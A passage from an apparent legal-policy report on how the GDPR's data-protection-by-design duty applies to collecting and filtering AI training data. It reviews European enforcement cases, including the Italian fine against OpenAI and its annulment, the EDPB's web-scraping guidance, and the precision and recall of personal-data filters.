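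According to the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC)'s *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)*, the lack of built-in security breached Article 25(1), and the tokens' unnecessarily broad access breached Article 25(2). Meta had removed the faulty function soon after it discovered the attack, and the DPC added only a reprimand to the fines. National Technology News' *Meta fined €250m over GDPR failings that led to 2018 breach* reports that Meta said it would appeal. The flaw was subtle because it came from a combination of features, but investigators could still trace it to a particular token with particular permissions.

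| Case | Design flaw | Provisions breached | Fine | Corrective order | Result on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Wohnen (2019) | Archive with no means of deletion | Articles 5 and 25(1) | €14.5 million | None known | Cut to €900,000 in 2026, not final |
| Instagram (September 2022) | Children's contact details and accounts open to the public | Articles 5 and 25, among others | €405 million, of which €75 million for Article 25 | Reprimand and specified changes | Meta announced an appeal, no result known |
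| Meta, scraped profiles (November 2022) | Users searchable by phone number by default | Article 25(1) and (2) | €265 million | Reprimand and specified changes | None known |
| TikTok (2023) | Teenagers' accounts public by default | Articles 5 and 25, among others | €345 million | Reprimand and compliance within three months | TikTok went to court, no result known |
| Meta, 2018 breach (2024) | Tokens with excessive access | Article 25(1) and (2), and Article 33 on reporting breaches | €251 million, of which €240 million for Article 25 | Reprimand | Meta announced an appeal, no result known |

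### Decisions in 2026

In April 2026 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined the postal company Poste Italiane and its payments subsidiary PostePay about €12.5 million in total, according to the law firm BRANDI's monthly *Newsletter data protection 07/2026* (2026). To detect malicious software, the companies' apps asked customers for access to data on the other apps on their phones, and threatened to restrict customers who refused. A list of someone's apps can reveal their health, religion or sexual orientation. The companies cited their duties to prevent fraud and secure payments, but the Garante found no legal basis for this particular processing and listed "privacy by design" among the other breaches. The companies had to design the collection more narrowly even though its purpose was respectable. Web crawling raises a similar problem when a developer who wants examples of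 written language also collects someone's diagnosis.

Other authorities have punished excessive storage without any reported use of Article 25. In February 2026 the Croatian authority fined an estate agency €100,000, mostly for poor staff training, but it also found 11,887 old customer agreements that the agency no longer had a reason to keep. In August 2026 Ireland's health service was fined €300,000 for breaching the storage limitation rule with its paper records, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Data Protection Commission fines MTCH €11 million*. An authority that found an old web crawl on a developer's servers could also act on the storage itself, without proving a fault in the system's design. The design duty adds most earlier, when the system has no means of deletion but the data are not yet out of date.

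Authorities are also limited in what they can order. BRANDI describes a case in which the Hamburg authority told Google to stop showing sexualised spam in the results for a woman's name. The authority described the kind of content to be removed but did not list the pages. In January 2026 the Hamburg Administrative Court held that the authority's powers to order erasure and restriction did not allow it to impose a general duty to filter. A developer would probably cite this judgment against an order to keep all harmful statements about Anna out of a model's answers. But the judgment relies on case law about search engines, and a developer that chose its own training data is in a weaker position than a search engine that links to other people's pages.

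### What an authority could see in a training pipeline

In nearly all of these cases, the authority could point to a setting, an interface, a permission or a storage period. France fined the chat service Discord €800,000 because clicking the "X" on its main window left users connected to a voice chat, where others could still hear them. Norway's authority ordered the roads administration to delete toll records, which it had kept for more than ten years because it had no automatic deletion. Italy fined Deliveroo €2.5 million after finding that its staff could open rider and customer data they did not need for their task. Even in a Hungarian case about software that judged callers' emotions, the authority relied on what the bank had failed to tell its customers and on its failure to weigh the risks, neither of which required analysing how the software reached its results.

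The pattern may partly reflect how cases start, since people complain about what they can see. The TikTok dispute suggests it also reflects what authorities can prove.

Much of a training pipeline is visible in this sense, including the list of sites the crawler avoids, the error rate of the phone-number filter, staff access to the corpus and the deletion date for the raw crawl. For a chat service, an authority could also check whether the developer trains on conversations unless users object, which is a default setting much like Instagram's.

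Arguing that the data were already public, or that someone else had made the mistake, would not help a developer either. In Finland, a credit information company called Bisnode drew on official court records that wrongly portrayed some debtors as unable or unwilling to pay. The Finnish authority found a breach of Article 25(1) because Bisnode could not tell which records it should use. Michelakaki and Barros Vale call such decisions a possible warning to businesses that train models on public sources. In another Finnish case, a parking company printed residents' home addresses on their permits and argued that anyone could look the addresses up. The authority replied that the company still had to show why it needed them.

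The weights have no comparable setting for an authority to inspect, but the Polish security decisions suggest another approach. Poland's authority fined the phone company Virgin Mobile Polska about €460,000 after a breach, and held that it should have tested its security regularly on a documented schedule. It also faulted the university with the badly protected passwords for never testing its software for weaknesses. An authority could likewise treat a failure to test for memorisation as the design flaw. It could assess whether the developer had made a serious attempt to find out if the weights held Anna's number, without having to know the answer itself. This would not settle what counts as a good test, and a developer could still run a weak one.

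### How far the archive resembles a model

Deutsche Wohnen is the closest precedent for a model trained without any means of removing a person's data, and it applies almost directly to the training corpus. A developer that stores years of raw crawls with no procedure for deleting one person's data has built much the same thing as the landlord's archive. The developer could hardly argue that current technology can't delete lines from files.

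The precedent is much weaker for the weights. The Regional Court relied on its finding that deletion was technically possible and reasonable for the company, and a developer may be able to show that deletion from a finished model is not. The landlord could move its documents to another archive, whereas a developer has no equivalent product to buy. The landlord's files also plainly contained personal data, but whether weights do is disputed. An authority could best reply that a developer that knows it cannot reliably remove a line after training can still remove it beforehand, when the design duty already applies. On this argument, the difficulty of deletion would make the duty to filter stricter. BlnBDI's view that deliberately building the archive made the breach worse supports this argument, but no court has applied that view to a model.

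An Austrian decision gives developers some support. A member of a shop's loyalty scheme asked the company to delete only part of his data, such as the times and places of his purchases. The company refused, but offered to delete everything it held about him. Austria's authority said that controllers should in principle be able to carry out partial deletions, but accepted that the scheme could not work if the company had to do so, and found no breach. A developer could similarly argue that a model cannot work if the developer must be able to remove any person's data from it on request. The comparison is imperfect, because the Austrian customer could leave the scheme and have all his data deleted. Anna never joined anything, and the developer could delete all her data only by retraining the model or withdrawing it.

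An enforcement decision may set a good precedent but come too late to affect the model it concerns. Six years and eight months passed between the fine against Deutsche Wohnen and the Regional Court's judgment, and more than six years between the Facebook breach and the DPC's decision. Deutsche Wohnen's archive was still worth correcting after that long, but a frontier developer would have replaced its model several times by then.

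## What authorities have done about AI training

Italy's Garante moved faster against OpenAI than Berlin's authority had against Deutsche Wohnen or Ireland's had against Facebook. It stopped ChatGPT within ten days of a data leak and fined OpenAI less than two years after the product's launch. A court has since annulled the fine without deciding whether OpenAI broke the law. Ireland's DPC has negotiated changes to several developers' training plans without issuing formal decisions.

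### The ban on ChatGPT and what it changed

On 20 March 2023 a software bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers, up to 440 of them in Italy. On 30 March the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante Privacy, 2024), the decision that later closed the case, lists broader concerns: OpenAI had not told people it was using their data, it had no evident legal basis for training, ChatGPT gave out false information about people, and nothing kept out children under 13.

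OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT in Italy. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if the company carried out nine measures. Several would help someone like Anna, who may never have used ChatGPT. OpenAI had to publish a notice that also addressed non-users, give them a way to object to the use of their data in training, and let them have false data corrected or, where correction was technically impossible, erased. It also had to change its legal basis for training on users' data from its contract with them to consent or legitimate interest. The remaining measures included an opt-out for users, an age gate, a plan for proper age verification and an information campaign in the Italian media.

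By 28 April OpenAI had published the notice and the online forms, added an age gate that relied on the user's declared date of birth, and chosen legitimate interest as its legal basis. The service then returned. In November 2023 OpenAI told the Garante that it corrected errors where it could, for example by fine-tuning, and where it could not, it kept the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers. The second measure is closer to an output filter than to the correction or erasure the Garante had asked for.

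OpenAI also had to describe its training. It said more than 99% of its pretraining data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, and that it left out sites holding large volumes of personal data. It argued that it could not exclude all personal information because the model needed such information to learn how language works and to answer questions. A patient forum consists mostly of discussion, so a filter aimed at directories of people could easily have let Anna's line through. The published decision omits part of OpenAI's account of its filtering, so outsiders cannot easily judge how thorough the filtering was.

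### The €15 million decision

The Garante adopted its final decision on 2 November 2024 and published it in December. It found five sets of breaches.

| What OpenAI had failed to do | Provisions | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Show that it had identified a legal basis before it began training | Articles 5(2) and 6 | €9 million, shared with the next two rows |
| Inform people properly about the use of their data, especially non-users | Articles 5(1)(a), 12 and 13 | See above |
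| Check the age of people who signed up | Articles 24 and 25(1) | See above |
| Report the March 2023 leak to the Garante | Article 33 | €320,000 |
| Carry out the information campaign as ordered | Article 83(5)(e) | €5.68 million |

The Garante held that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal basis for training ChatGPT in time. The first draft of OpenAI's impact assessment dated from February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch, and its written assessment of legitimate interest was undated. The finding did not depend on whether legitimate interest can justify training on web text. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a commentary published the day after the fine was annulled, makes the broader claim that OpenAI trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis.

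Article 25(1) was among the provisions the Garante found OpenAI had breached, but only because of the missing age checks. OpenAI's terms excluded children under 13 and required parental permission for older minors, but the company checked neither condition at sign-up. In its defence, OpenAI cited what it called privacy-by-design measures for training on users' conversations. It said it separated the conversations from users' accounts, filtered out personal identifiers and had human reviewers look for any the filter had missed. The Garante replied that its charge concerned registration, an earlier stage of the processing, and it did not assess these measures under Article 25. As in the social network cases, it applied the article to a part of the service that users could see.

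In setting the fine, the Garante treated OpenAI's efforts to limit personal data in training as a mitigating factor and the lack of adequate safeguards at launch as an aggravating one. OpenAI's turnover in 2023 was about €948 million, so the 4% ceiling was roughly €38 million. The €9 million for the three linked breaches was about a quarter of that. More than a third of the total fine was for mishandling a publicity campaign. The Garante also ordered a new campaign, to run for six months on radio and television, in newspapers and online.

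OpenAI argued that it was not at fault, citing the Court of Justice's Deutsche Wohnen ruling. It said it had released ChatGPT as a research preview and had not expected it to become a major consumer product. The Garante answered that a company must comply before it processes personal data, and that waiting to see whether the service succeeded was itself negligent.

OpenAI also argued that the GDPR did not apply to it before 30 November 2022, because it had no office in the Union and offered nothing to people there. The design duty starts when a controller plans its processing, but a foreign developer may plan and finish training a model before it offers anything in Europe. If OpenAI is right, the duty would reach such a developer only after the model was trained, too late to filter the corpus for that model.

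### Why the Court of Rome annulled the fine

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds, including this one. In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI guaranteed the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision on the sole ground that the Garante was no longer the competent authority (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the leak. The DPC recognised it as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024 and so became OpenAI's lead authority. The Garante had opened formal proceedings about three weeks earlier but did not decide the case until November. It tried to divide the case by date, keeping the breaches it considered finished before the DPC took over and sending the DPC those still going on, including the false statements in ChatGPT's answers.

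The judge, Damiana Colla, found no legal basis for this division. She relied on EDPB Opinion 8/2019, which deals with companies that acquire or move an EU establishment while a case is pending. Under the opinion, the case passes to the new lead authority unless another authority has already adopted a final decision. The Garante pointed out that the EDPB had described the opinion as "mainly" about continuing breaches, but the judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". She also thought it illogical to make an authority's competence depend on whether a breach had ended, because a court would then have to examine the merits before it knew who was entitled to decide them. She noted that other national authorities had already passed their OpenAI files to the Irish authority.

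The court's reasons became public on 28 May 2026, according to the trade news site PPC Land (2026). A week later, the lawyers Christakis and Monga (2026) objected in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the judge had shown why the Garante lost competence over the case but not how the DPC could have gained it. A lead authority's competence comes from the company's EU establishment, and OpenAI had none when it launched ChatGPT. If the DPC cannot act on what happened before OpenAI had one, perhaps no authority can. They give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with no EU establishment that about a dozen authorities are investigating. On the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could open an EU office a month before the first fine and defeat all the pending cases.

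This gap is a real risk but not a certainty. Under the EDPB opinion, the transferred case continues before the new lead authority, which would make little sense if that authority could not decide it. But the opinion is only guidance, and Christakis and Monga reasonably suggest that the Court of Justice may have to settle the point. The gap would be especially damaging to the design duty, because a foreign developer makes its main design choices before it has any reason to open a European office.

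The court did not decide whether the GDPR applied to OpenAI's training before the launch, whether OpenAI had a legal basis for it, whether the lack of age checks breached Article 25, or whether the fine was proportionate. In June 2026 PPC Land noted that the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* lists no appeal after the annulment.

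### Other cases against chatbot providers

Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also looked into ChatGPT in 2023, and the EDPB set up a task force to coordinate them. Cross-Border Data Forum reports that none of them had published a final decision on the launch period by March 2026.

The Garante has since acted against other companies. In 2025 it fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million for lacking a legal basis and effective age checks, and opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the underlying model. In July 2026 it fined the operator of Character.AI, which lets users chat with invented characters, €158,000. The problems included a late impact assessment and weak protection for minors, according to *AI*, a report by the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. Neither case gives much guidance on what a frontier developer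 must do with its training data.

The Garante took more drastic action against DeepSeek. In January 2025 it barred the company from processing the data of people in Italy, after DeepSeek denied that European law applied to it. The ban, still in place in March 2026, keeps the service off the Italian market but does not change the model or its training corpus.

### Meta's pause and X's undertaking

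In 2024 Meta planned to train its language models on posts that adults in the EU had made public on Facebook and Instagram. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) persuaded the company to pause in June, after what the Cross-Border Data Forum calls intensive engagement. The DPC then asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for a general opinion on AI models, which the EDPB adopted that December as Opinion 28/2024. Meta began training in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, de-identification of the data and filtering of the model's outputs. The Forum's commentator thinks the final conditions "bore little resemblance" to the original plan.

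Most of these safeguards work before training, when an objection can still keep a post out of the corpus. They work best for Meta's own users, who can receive a notice and fill in a form. If a friend posted publicly about Anna's illness, Anna might never learn that there was a post to object to.

A German consumer association tried to stop Meta's AI training in court. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused its urgent application in May 2025, taking the provisional view that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. The decision is one of the few court rulings on whether AI training is lawful under the GDPR, but it came from summary proceedings and does not bind the DPC or courts in other countries.

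In August 2024 the DPC applied urgently to the Irish High Court to stop X from using EU users' public posts to train Grok, a chatbot made by xAI. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, no lead authority had used such powers over AI before. X agreed to suspend the processing permanently, and the proceedings ended in September without a judgment on whether the training had been lawful. The agreement kept the posts out of further training, but such an undertaking does not by itself change weights already trained on the data.

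In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's use of public posts to train Grok. No decision is known. The inquiry could produce a reasoned finding on a frontier developer's choice of training data, which the 2024 proceedings did not produce.

### How the DPC reviews products before launch

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) also reviews many AI products that never become public disputes. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the DPC's report on its work from 2021 to 2025, calls this practice a quasi-regulatory sandbox. A regulatory sandbox usually lets a company test a product under a regulator's supervision. In the DPC's version, a company voluntarily presents its plans before it starts processing data. The stated aim is to build data protection by design and by default into the product at the earliest stage, and to find serious risks before the product reaches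 the European market.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) examines the briefings, risk assessments and technical documents that the company supplies, and responds to them. Most of these engagements ended in recommendations, according to the *DPC AI Insights Report*, which summarises the DPC's findings. The DPC says it is ready to intervene urgently where a company does not deal with a risk adequately. It credits the process with improvements in legal basis, transparency, data minimisation and the protection of children.

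The reviews covered about 180 AI products and services over the five years, an average of 36 a year (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). Woollacott adds that 72% of the supervision team's "decisions" involved transparency. The figure probably refers to recommendations, since the team mostly issues those. Another major theme was how companies use legitimate interest to justify AI training. The DPC also insists that explaining afterwards does not make up for failing to inform people beforehand. Developers that train on web text will find this difficult, because they usually can't contact people like Anna before they copy the page.

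The DPC's voluntary reviews can start earlier than the formal consultation under Article 36 and can cover lesser risks. But a company can decline to take part, and a recommendation does not bind it as an order would. The number of products reviewed therefore reflects the DPC's workload. It does not show how often companies followed the advice or whether their measures were effective, which is the central test under Article 25.

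### The commitments on private messages

The clearest recent result of this approach concerns AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user and may need access to the user's accounts. Suppose a newly diagnosed patient finds Anna through the forum and they start emailing each other. If he later connects an agent to his mailbox, it can read everything Anna has written to him about her illness. She hasn't agreed to this and probably doesn't know about it.

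Several companies had planned to train their models on data that agents and similar tools extracted from private messages. On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that these companies had promised not to. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools and AI model* (2026) describes training on private communications as a serious intrusion on users and non-users, and incompatible with the GDPR. Several companies also made commitments about special category data, on which talks continue. The DPC says it will take further action if necessary.

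The commitments cover only training, so an agent may still read Anna's emails to answer them. An authority can check the commitments by asking a developer where each part of the corpus came from, inspecting the systems that move data from the agent to the training files, and searching those files for messages. The commitments also came before the companies had carried out their plans. If the DPC had learned of the practice only afterwards, it would have faced the much harder problem of removing Anna's emails from a finished model.

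### Engagement or formal enforcement

The main argument for engagement is timing. Article 25 requires a controller to act while it is still choosing its means, and an authority that reviews the plans at that stage can influence the choice. The DPC obtained the December commitments after what it describes as weeks of talks, but it took more than six years to reach a decision on the 2018 Facebook breach. Early review also gives an authority access to internal documents that no complainant would see. That access partly offsets the tendency of Article 25 cases to focus on settings and screens visible from outside.

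Critics reply that when regulators negotiate privately with a company, others do not learn what the law requires. The Cross-Border Data Forum's commentator accepts that engagement has improved particular practices, but considers it no substitute for decisions that set precedents and clarify the rules for the market. In its December statement, the DPC declared training on private communications unlawful without naming the companies, identifying the provision they would have breached or explaining its reasoning. A developer that wanted to train on semi-public group chats would therefore struggle to work out where the limit lies.

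Secrecy also makes it harder to answer suspicions about the regulator. In September 2025 Ireland appointed Niamh Sweeney, who had spent nearly eight years at Meta, as one of its three data protection commissioners. PPC Land reports that the privacy group noyb attacked the appointment. The DPC may well have been strict with the companies it reviewed, but outsiders can't check this without seeing what it asked them to change and what it allowed.

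Formal enforcement also has problems deterring companies. Alliance Risk figures cited by PPC Land show that courts have annulled, or companies are contesting, about €2.8 billion of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced since 2018. According to noyb, Ireland had collected only 0.6% of its fines against major companies by September 2025. noyb is a persistent critic of the DPC, and appeals account for much of the delay, but a company deciding how to train a model would still notice how little Ireland has collected.

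A court ruling that annuls a fine can still set useful law. Days before the Rome judgment, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality, but it largely upheld the findings that Amazon had broken the GDPR. The Rome judgment produced no such findings about OpenAI. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, the Garante had removed its decision from its website after the court suspended it.

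Engagement has produced better results so far, but these cases do not show that it works without the threat of enforcement. X gave its undertaking after the DPC had gone to court, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT while a ban was in force. Meta agreed its pause with the DPC, which had already fined it and its subsidiaries more than €2 billion. Companies would have less reason to accept the DPC's recommendations if it rarely followed them with formal decisions. Engagement also requires a company that is willing to deal with the regulator, and DeepSeek was not, denying that the law applied to it.

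## Designing data protection into the collection and filtering of training data

Ireland's DPC advises developers in private, so its reviews teach other engineers little about how to build a lawful corpus. The most detailed public guidance is the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted on 7 July 2026. It applies to private organisations that train generative models on data they scrape from external websites or on datasets someone else has scraped. The text is still a draft. The consultation closed on 30 October, and in mid-November the EDPB's website still had only the first version. IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* (2026), a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, predicts small changes rather than a new structure.

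The EDPB derives most of its measures from the principle of data minimisation and does not rely on Article 25. But it divides them into steps taken before collection and steps taken during or after it, much as Article 25's design duty applies both when processing is planned and when it is carried out.

### Deciding what to collect

The EDPB distinguishes targeted from untargeted scraping by how restrictive the collection criteria are, whatever software the developer uses. Targeted scraping follows criteria such as a topic, a language or a web domain. In untargeted scraping, the crawler follows every link it finds, so a short starting list can grow to cover a large part of the web. A developer who sets fewer limits knows less about whose data the crawler has collected. The distinction is a matter of degree, since a criterion such as "all pages in German" still covers the personal data of millions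 of people.

Before the crawl starts, the developer should define precise criteria, map the data it expects to find, and filter out categories it does not need, such as bank transactions and location data. It should also exclude sites that "structurally contain" such data or data about vulnerable people, such as social networks used mainly by minors. The EDPB accepts that minimisation allows a very large corpus, provided the model needs any personal data it contains.

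An engineer can implement much of this as a list of excluded addresses that the crawler checks before it fetches a page. If patient forums are on the list, Anna's line never reaches the developer's servers, and no later filter has to recognise her name or diagnosis. This is the most reliable protection available at the corpus stage, but also the least selective, because it excludes everything else on the forum too. A narrower rule could exclude only the forum's member list, if that list has its own address.

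France's data protection authority, the CNIL, had already published recommendations on scraping in June 2025. Mondaq's *Web Scraping for AI Training in France* explains that the CNIL requires developers to filter by precise criteria, and recommends excluding whole types of site where such criteria are not possible. The EDPB, by contrast, lists both measures together, so a developer with good filters would still have to exclude those types of site.

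A developer that downloads a ready-made crawl still has these duties. In the EDPB's view, the organisation that scraped the data and the developer that trains on them are in principle each responsible for their own processing.

The EDPB also tells developers to consider using synthetic (artificially generated) data in place of personal data. A developer could have a model write fictional forum posts about multiple sclerosis, which would show how patients describe their symptoms without exposing any real patient. But a model that has memorised real posts might repeat parts of them, so the developer would have to filter the synthetic text as well. Synthetic text also cannot replace personal data when the model being trained has to learn facts about real people, such as politicians.

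### Websites that object to crawlers

The EDPB wants developers to leave out websites that clearly oppose scraping. Sites usually signal this with robots.txt, a text file that lists the pages that some or all crawlers may not visit. Darous (2026), an engineer at the CNIL, examines this and newer signals for the regulator in *S'opposer à la collecte de données par des robots moissonneurs*. He reports that about 81% of the 37 million domains in a 2023 Common Crawl collection had a robots.txt file. Having the file does not mean that a site objects to scraping, because the file can also allow everything.

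Publishers cannot use robots.txt to refuse AI training in general. They have to name each crawler, so a site that wants to appear in search engines but not in training data must know the name of every AI company's crawler. Newer, less established formats address this. A file called ai.txt lets a site refuse AI training by type of content, and a protocol called TDMRep lets it reserve its rights over text and data mining, but fewer than 0.002% of sites had adopted TDMRep. All of these signals work only if the crawler's operator chooses to obey them.

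They also express the publisher's wishes, not those of the people whose data is on the page. The forum's operator can block crawlers from the members' list, but Anna cannot. Darous concludes that no one has yet built a way for each person to object. The EDPB adds that a missing robots.txt file does not amount to consent.

Old crawls may also not reflect websites' current restrictions. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examines DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images. Its curators took the image addresses from Common Crawl snapshots made between 2014 and 2022, before many sites began to restrict AI crawlers. The image download tool followed instructions attached to individual images but ignored the sites' current robots.txt files. A developer that reuses an archive would have to recheck its addresses to respect objections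 made since.

### Finding phone numbers and other identifiers

For text that does reach the corpus, the EDPB recommends filters that recognise personal data by their format, such as phone numbers and social security numbers. Engineers usually write these filters as regular expressions, which describe patterns of characters. A pattern for North American phone numbers might match three digits, then three, then four, with or without separators. The program deletes each match or replaces it with a marker. This method is fast enough for billions of pages, but a ten-digit pattern would miss Anna's seven-digit number, 555 0142. A looser pattern would catch it but would also match more dates and order numbers.

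Two figures describe such a filter. Recall is the share of the pages with a phone number that the filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged pages that really contain one. Suppose a developer has 1 billion pages, of which 2% contain a phone number, and a filter with 95% recall and 80% precision:

- Pages with a phone number: 2% of 1 billion = 20 million
- Pages correctly flagged: 95% of 20 million = 19 million
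- Pages missed: 20 million − 19 million = 1 million
- All pages flagged: 19 million ÷ 0.80 = 23.75 million
- Pages wrongly flagged: 23.75 million − 19 million = 4.75 million

The harm from wrong flags depends on whether the developer masks the matching digits or deletes the whole page. Masking removes something like a part number from each of 4.75 million pages, while deletion discards almost 0.5% of the corpus with no privacy benefit. A developer that masks can therefore use a looser filter, with higher recall, than one that deletes.

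Real filters can be much less precise. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) ran two sets of patterns over the Pile, a public corpus from 2020 that contains code, patents and scientific papers as well as web text, and checked 1,750 of the matches by hand. The older set had a precision of almost zero for phone numbers. Their own set, which also checks area codes and looks for nearby signs of a part number or ISBN, reached about 30%. One typical false match was a ten-digit constant in code that began with the Dallas area code. At 30% precision, the filter in the example would wrongly flag about 44 million pages. Email addresses are easier to detect, and the study's estimates imply that about 77% of the email matches were genuine.

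Subramani and colleagues did not measure recall, because annotators would have had to read whole documents to find what the filters had missed. In the example, only one page in fifty contains a phone number, so staff would have to read about 50,000 random pages to find 1,000 that do. A frontier developer could afford this, especially if a language model did the first reading. It would also need to know the recall, because the EDPB suggests the false-negative rate as an indicator of effectiveness under Article 25, and precision does not measure it.

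Names have no fixed format, so pattern matching cannot find them, which leaves a large gap. *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of C4, a well-known web corpus, in which names made up 97.3% of the personal information that a detection tool found. Software that recognises names is much slower than pattern matching, and it would still have to leave public figures' names in the data.

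Where feasible, the EDPB wants developers to anonymise personal data or at least pseudonymise them, for instance by replacing names with placeholders during training. Pseudonymisation protects people less in a web corpus than in a private database. If a developer replaced "Anna Berg" with "Person 4812" but left the rest of her entry intact, anyone with the altered text could search the web for the remaining words and find the original page.

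### Recognising a diagnosis

Special category data are harder to detect than phone numbers, because software has to find a person and a sensitive fact and determine whether the fact is about that person. Minamoto and colleagues tested ways to detect the medical history, disabilities and involvement in crime of identifiable people in Japanese web text. These categories come from Japanese law and only partly match those in Article 9. They had language models label example texts, then trained smaller, faster classifiers on 9,540 of them.

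On held-back parts of this labelled set, the best classifier scored above 95% on every measure. The team then applied it to about a million web texts that contained names, and two people checked samples of what it flagged. They judged that only 47% and 45% of these texts contained sensitive information about an identifiable person. Nearly all the rest discussed illness, crime or disability in general terms. A far larger language model was right about 70% of the time. Reporting only the first test would greatly overstate how well the filter worked. The second test did not measure how many sensitive texts the classifiers missed in the wider corpus.

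The team estimated that the best small classifier would need more than a month on eight graphics processors (GPUs) to process a corpus of 184 million texts. A cruder one could finish within a day on eight ordinary processor cores, but fewer than a quarter of its flags were correct. The researchers suggest running a fast classifier first, then a better model on whatever it flags. This would suit a university, but a frontier developer would find it harder to cite cost as a reason not to run the better classifier on everything. Processing 10 billion pages at that classifier's rate would take about 430 GPUs a little over a month, which is modest compared with the hardware used to train a leading model.

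### Removing repeated text

The EDPB mentions deduplication as a way to limit memorisation, since a model is more likely to reproduce text that appears many times in its training data. For near copies, Darous points to SimHash, which gives each page a short fingerprint. SimHash turns every word into a string of, say, 64 ones and zeros. At each of the 64 positions, it counts whether ones or zeros are more common among the words and records the more common digit in the page's fingerprint. Changing a few words rarely changes many of these digits, so two copies of an article with different advertisements will have almost the same fingerprint.

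Like other methods that compare whole pages, SimHash would miss Anna's line if two otherwise different pages both contained it. The developer could also search for repeated passages inside pages, but it would have to set a minimum length to avoid deleting ordinary phrases. With a minimum of 50 tokens, the search would miss Anna's line, which is only about twenty tokens long. Deduplication lowers the chance that a model will memorise Anna's line, but it does not remove her from the corpus, because even perfect deduplication leaves one copy of everything.

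### Audits of real corpora

Hong and colleagues carried out the most thorough audit considered here. They downloaded a random 0.1% of CommonPool, or 12.8 million entries, and searched the images for words such as "resume". Of the 3,634 images they found and could open, 805 showed a legible résumé that was not obviously fake. For 168 of these, the team found a public profile or news report that shared at least three details with the résumé. Scaled up to the full dataset, this gives between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés of real people, with 95% confidence. The true number is probably higher, because a keyword search misses some résumés and many people have no public profile.

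The audit also tested the face-detection software that CommonPool's curators had used so that the download tool would blur faces by default. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector on 100,000 random images and examined the 1,445 in which only the second detector had found a face. Of these, 854 contained a real human face. Across the whole dataset, this implies between 100 and 119 million images with unblurred faces, though most of the faces were small and of poor quality. The curators had themselves measured the software's recall at about 91%, a figure that a developer could report as a success despite the number of images it missed.

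Excluding sensitive websites would have removed only some of the sensitive data. The researchers found 22 captions that gave a person's full name and sexual orientation, eight of them from news sites. News sites also supplied about a third of the 42 captions that linked a name to a religion. Some of these people had probably told a reporter about themselves, but training AI is a different purpose from publishing a news story.

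The audit covered images and their captions, and analysed text mainly in English. It doesn't show how much personal data a frontier developer's text corpus contains. Outsiders could audit CommonPool because its curators had published the web address of every image, but nobody outside the company could do the same with a closed corpus.

The EDPB wants more developers to publish their sources. A developer need not write to each person in its corpus if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but it must then make the information public, including precisely where the data came from. The EDPB considers it good practice to offer a searchable list of domains and page addresses with the dates of collection. If a complete list is not feasible, the developer should describe the types of source it left out and explain why. Anna could then at least check whether the forum was on the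 list. But a list of individual pages would also help people who want to collect such data themselves, so a list of domains may be safer for sensitive sites.

Open projects already describe their filters. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss open model, lists patterns for email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers, which would leave Anna's phone number in place. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), on a corpus of openly licensed text, lists email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers. Minamoto and colleagues report that the makers of Dolma 3, another open corpus, use a language model that may also remove sensitive details, but only on parts of the data such as PDF documents. A list of identifier types does not show how many identifiers the filter missed, but the public learned even less about OpenAI's filters from the Garante's decision.

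### How design measures count towards a legal basis

The developer also needs a legal basis for all of this, usually legitimate interest. The EDPB sets out three conditions for relying on it, and the developer must meet all three.

The developer must first have a legitimate interest, meaning one that is lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. Most developers should be able to meet this requirement. For a general-purpose model, the EDPB recommends that the developer describe the aim of the development, for instance whether it is commercial or scientific.

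The processing must also be necessary, which means that it serves the stated interest and that no less intrusive method would be equally effective. Design choices affect this test because a narrower crawl, pseudonymised text or synthetic data may be such a method. CommonPool's curators trained image models with and without blurred faces and found similar performance on their tests, so it would be hard to argue that recognisable faces were necessary for those models, at least. A developer of text models that ran the same experiment with masked phone numbers would have good evidence of whether the real numbers were necessary.

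Finally, the developer must balance its interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned. The balance depends on how sensitive the data are, what could happen to people and what they could reasonably expect. According to the EDPB, people can expect scraping if they post on an open platform that warns users about it, but not if the platform prohibits it. Anna had little reason to expect it, because the EDPB suggests that people may not be reasonably aware of how accessible their details are in an online directory, and a members' list with phone numbers closely resembles one.

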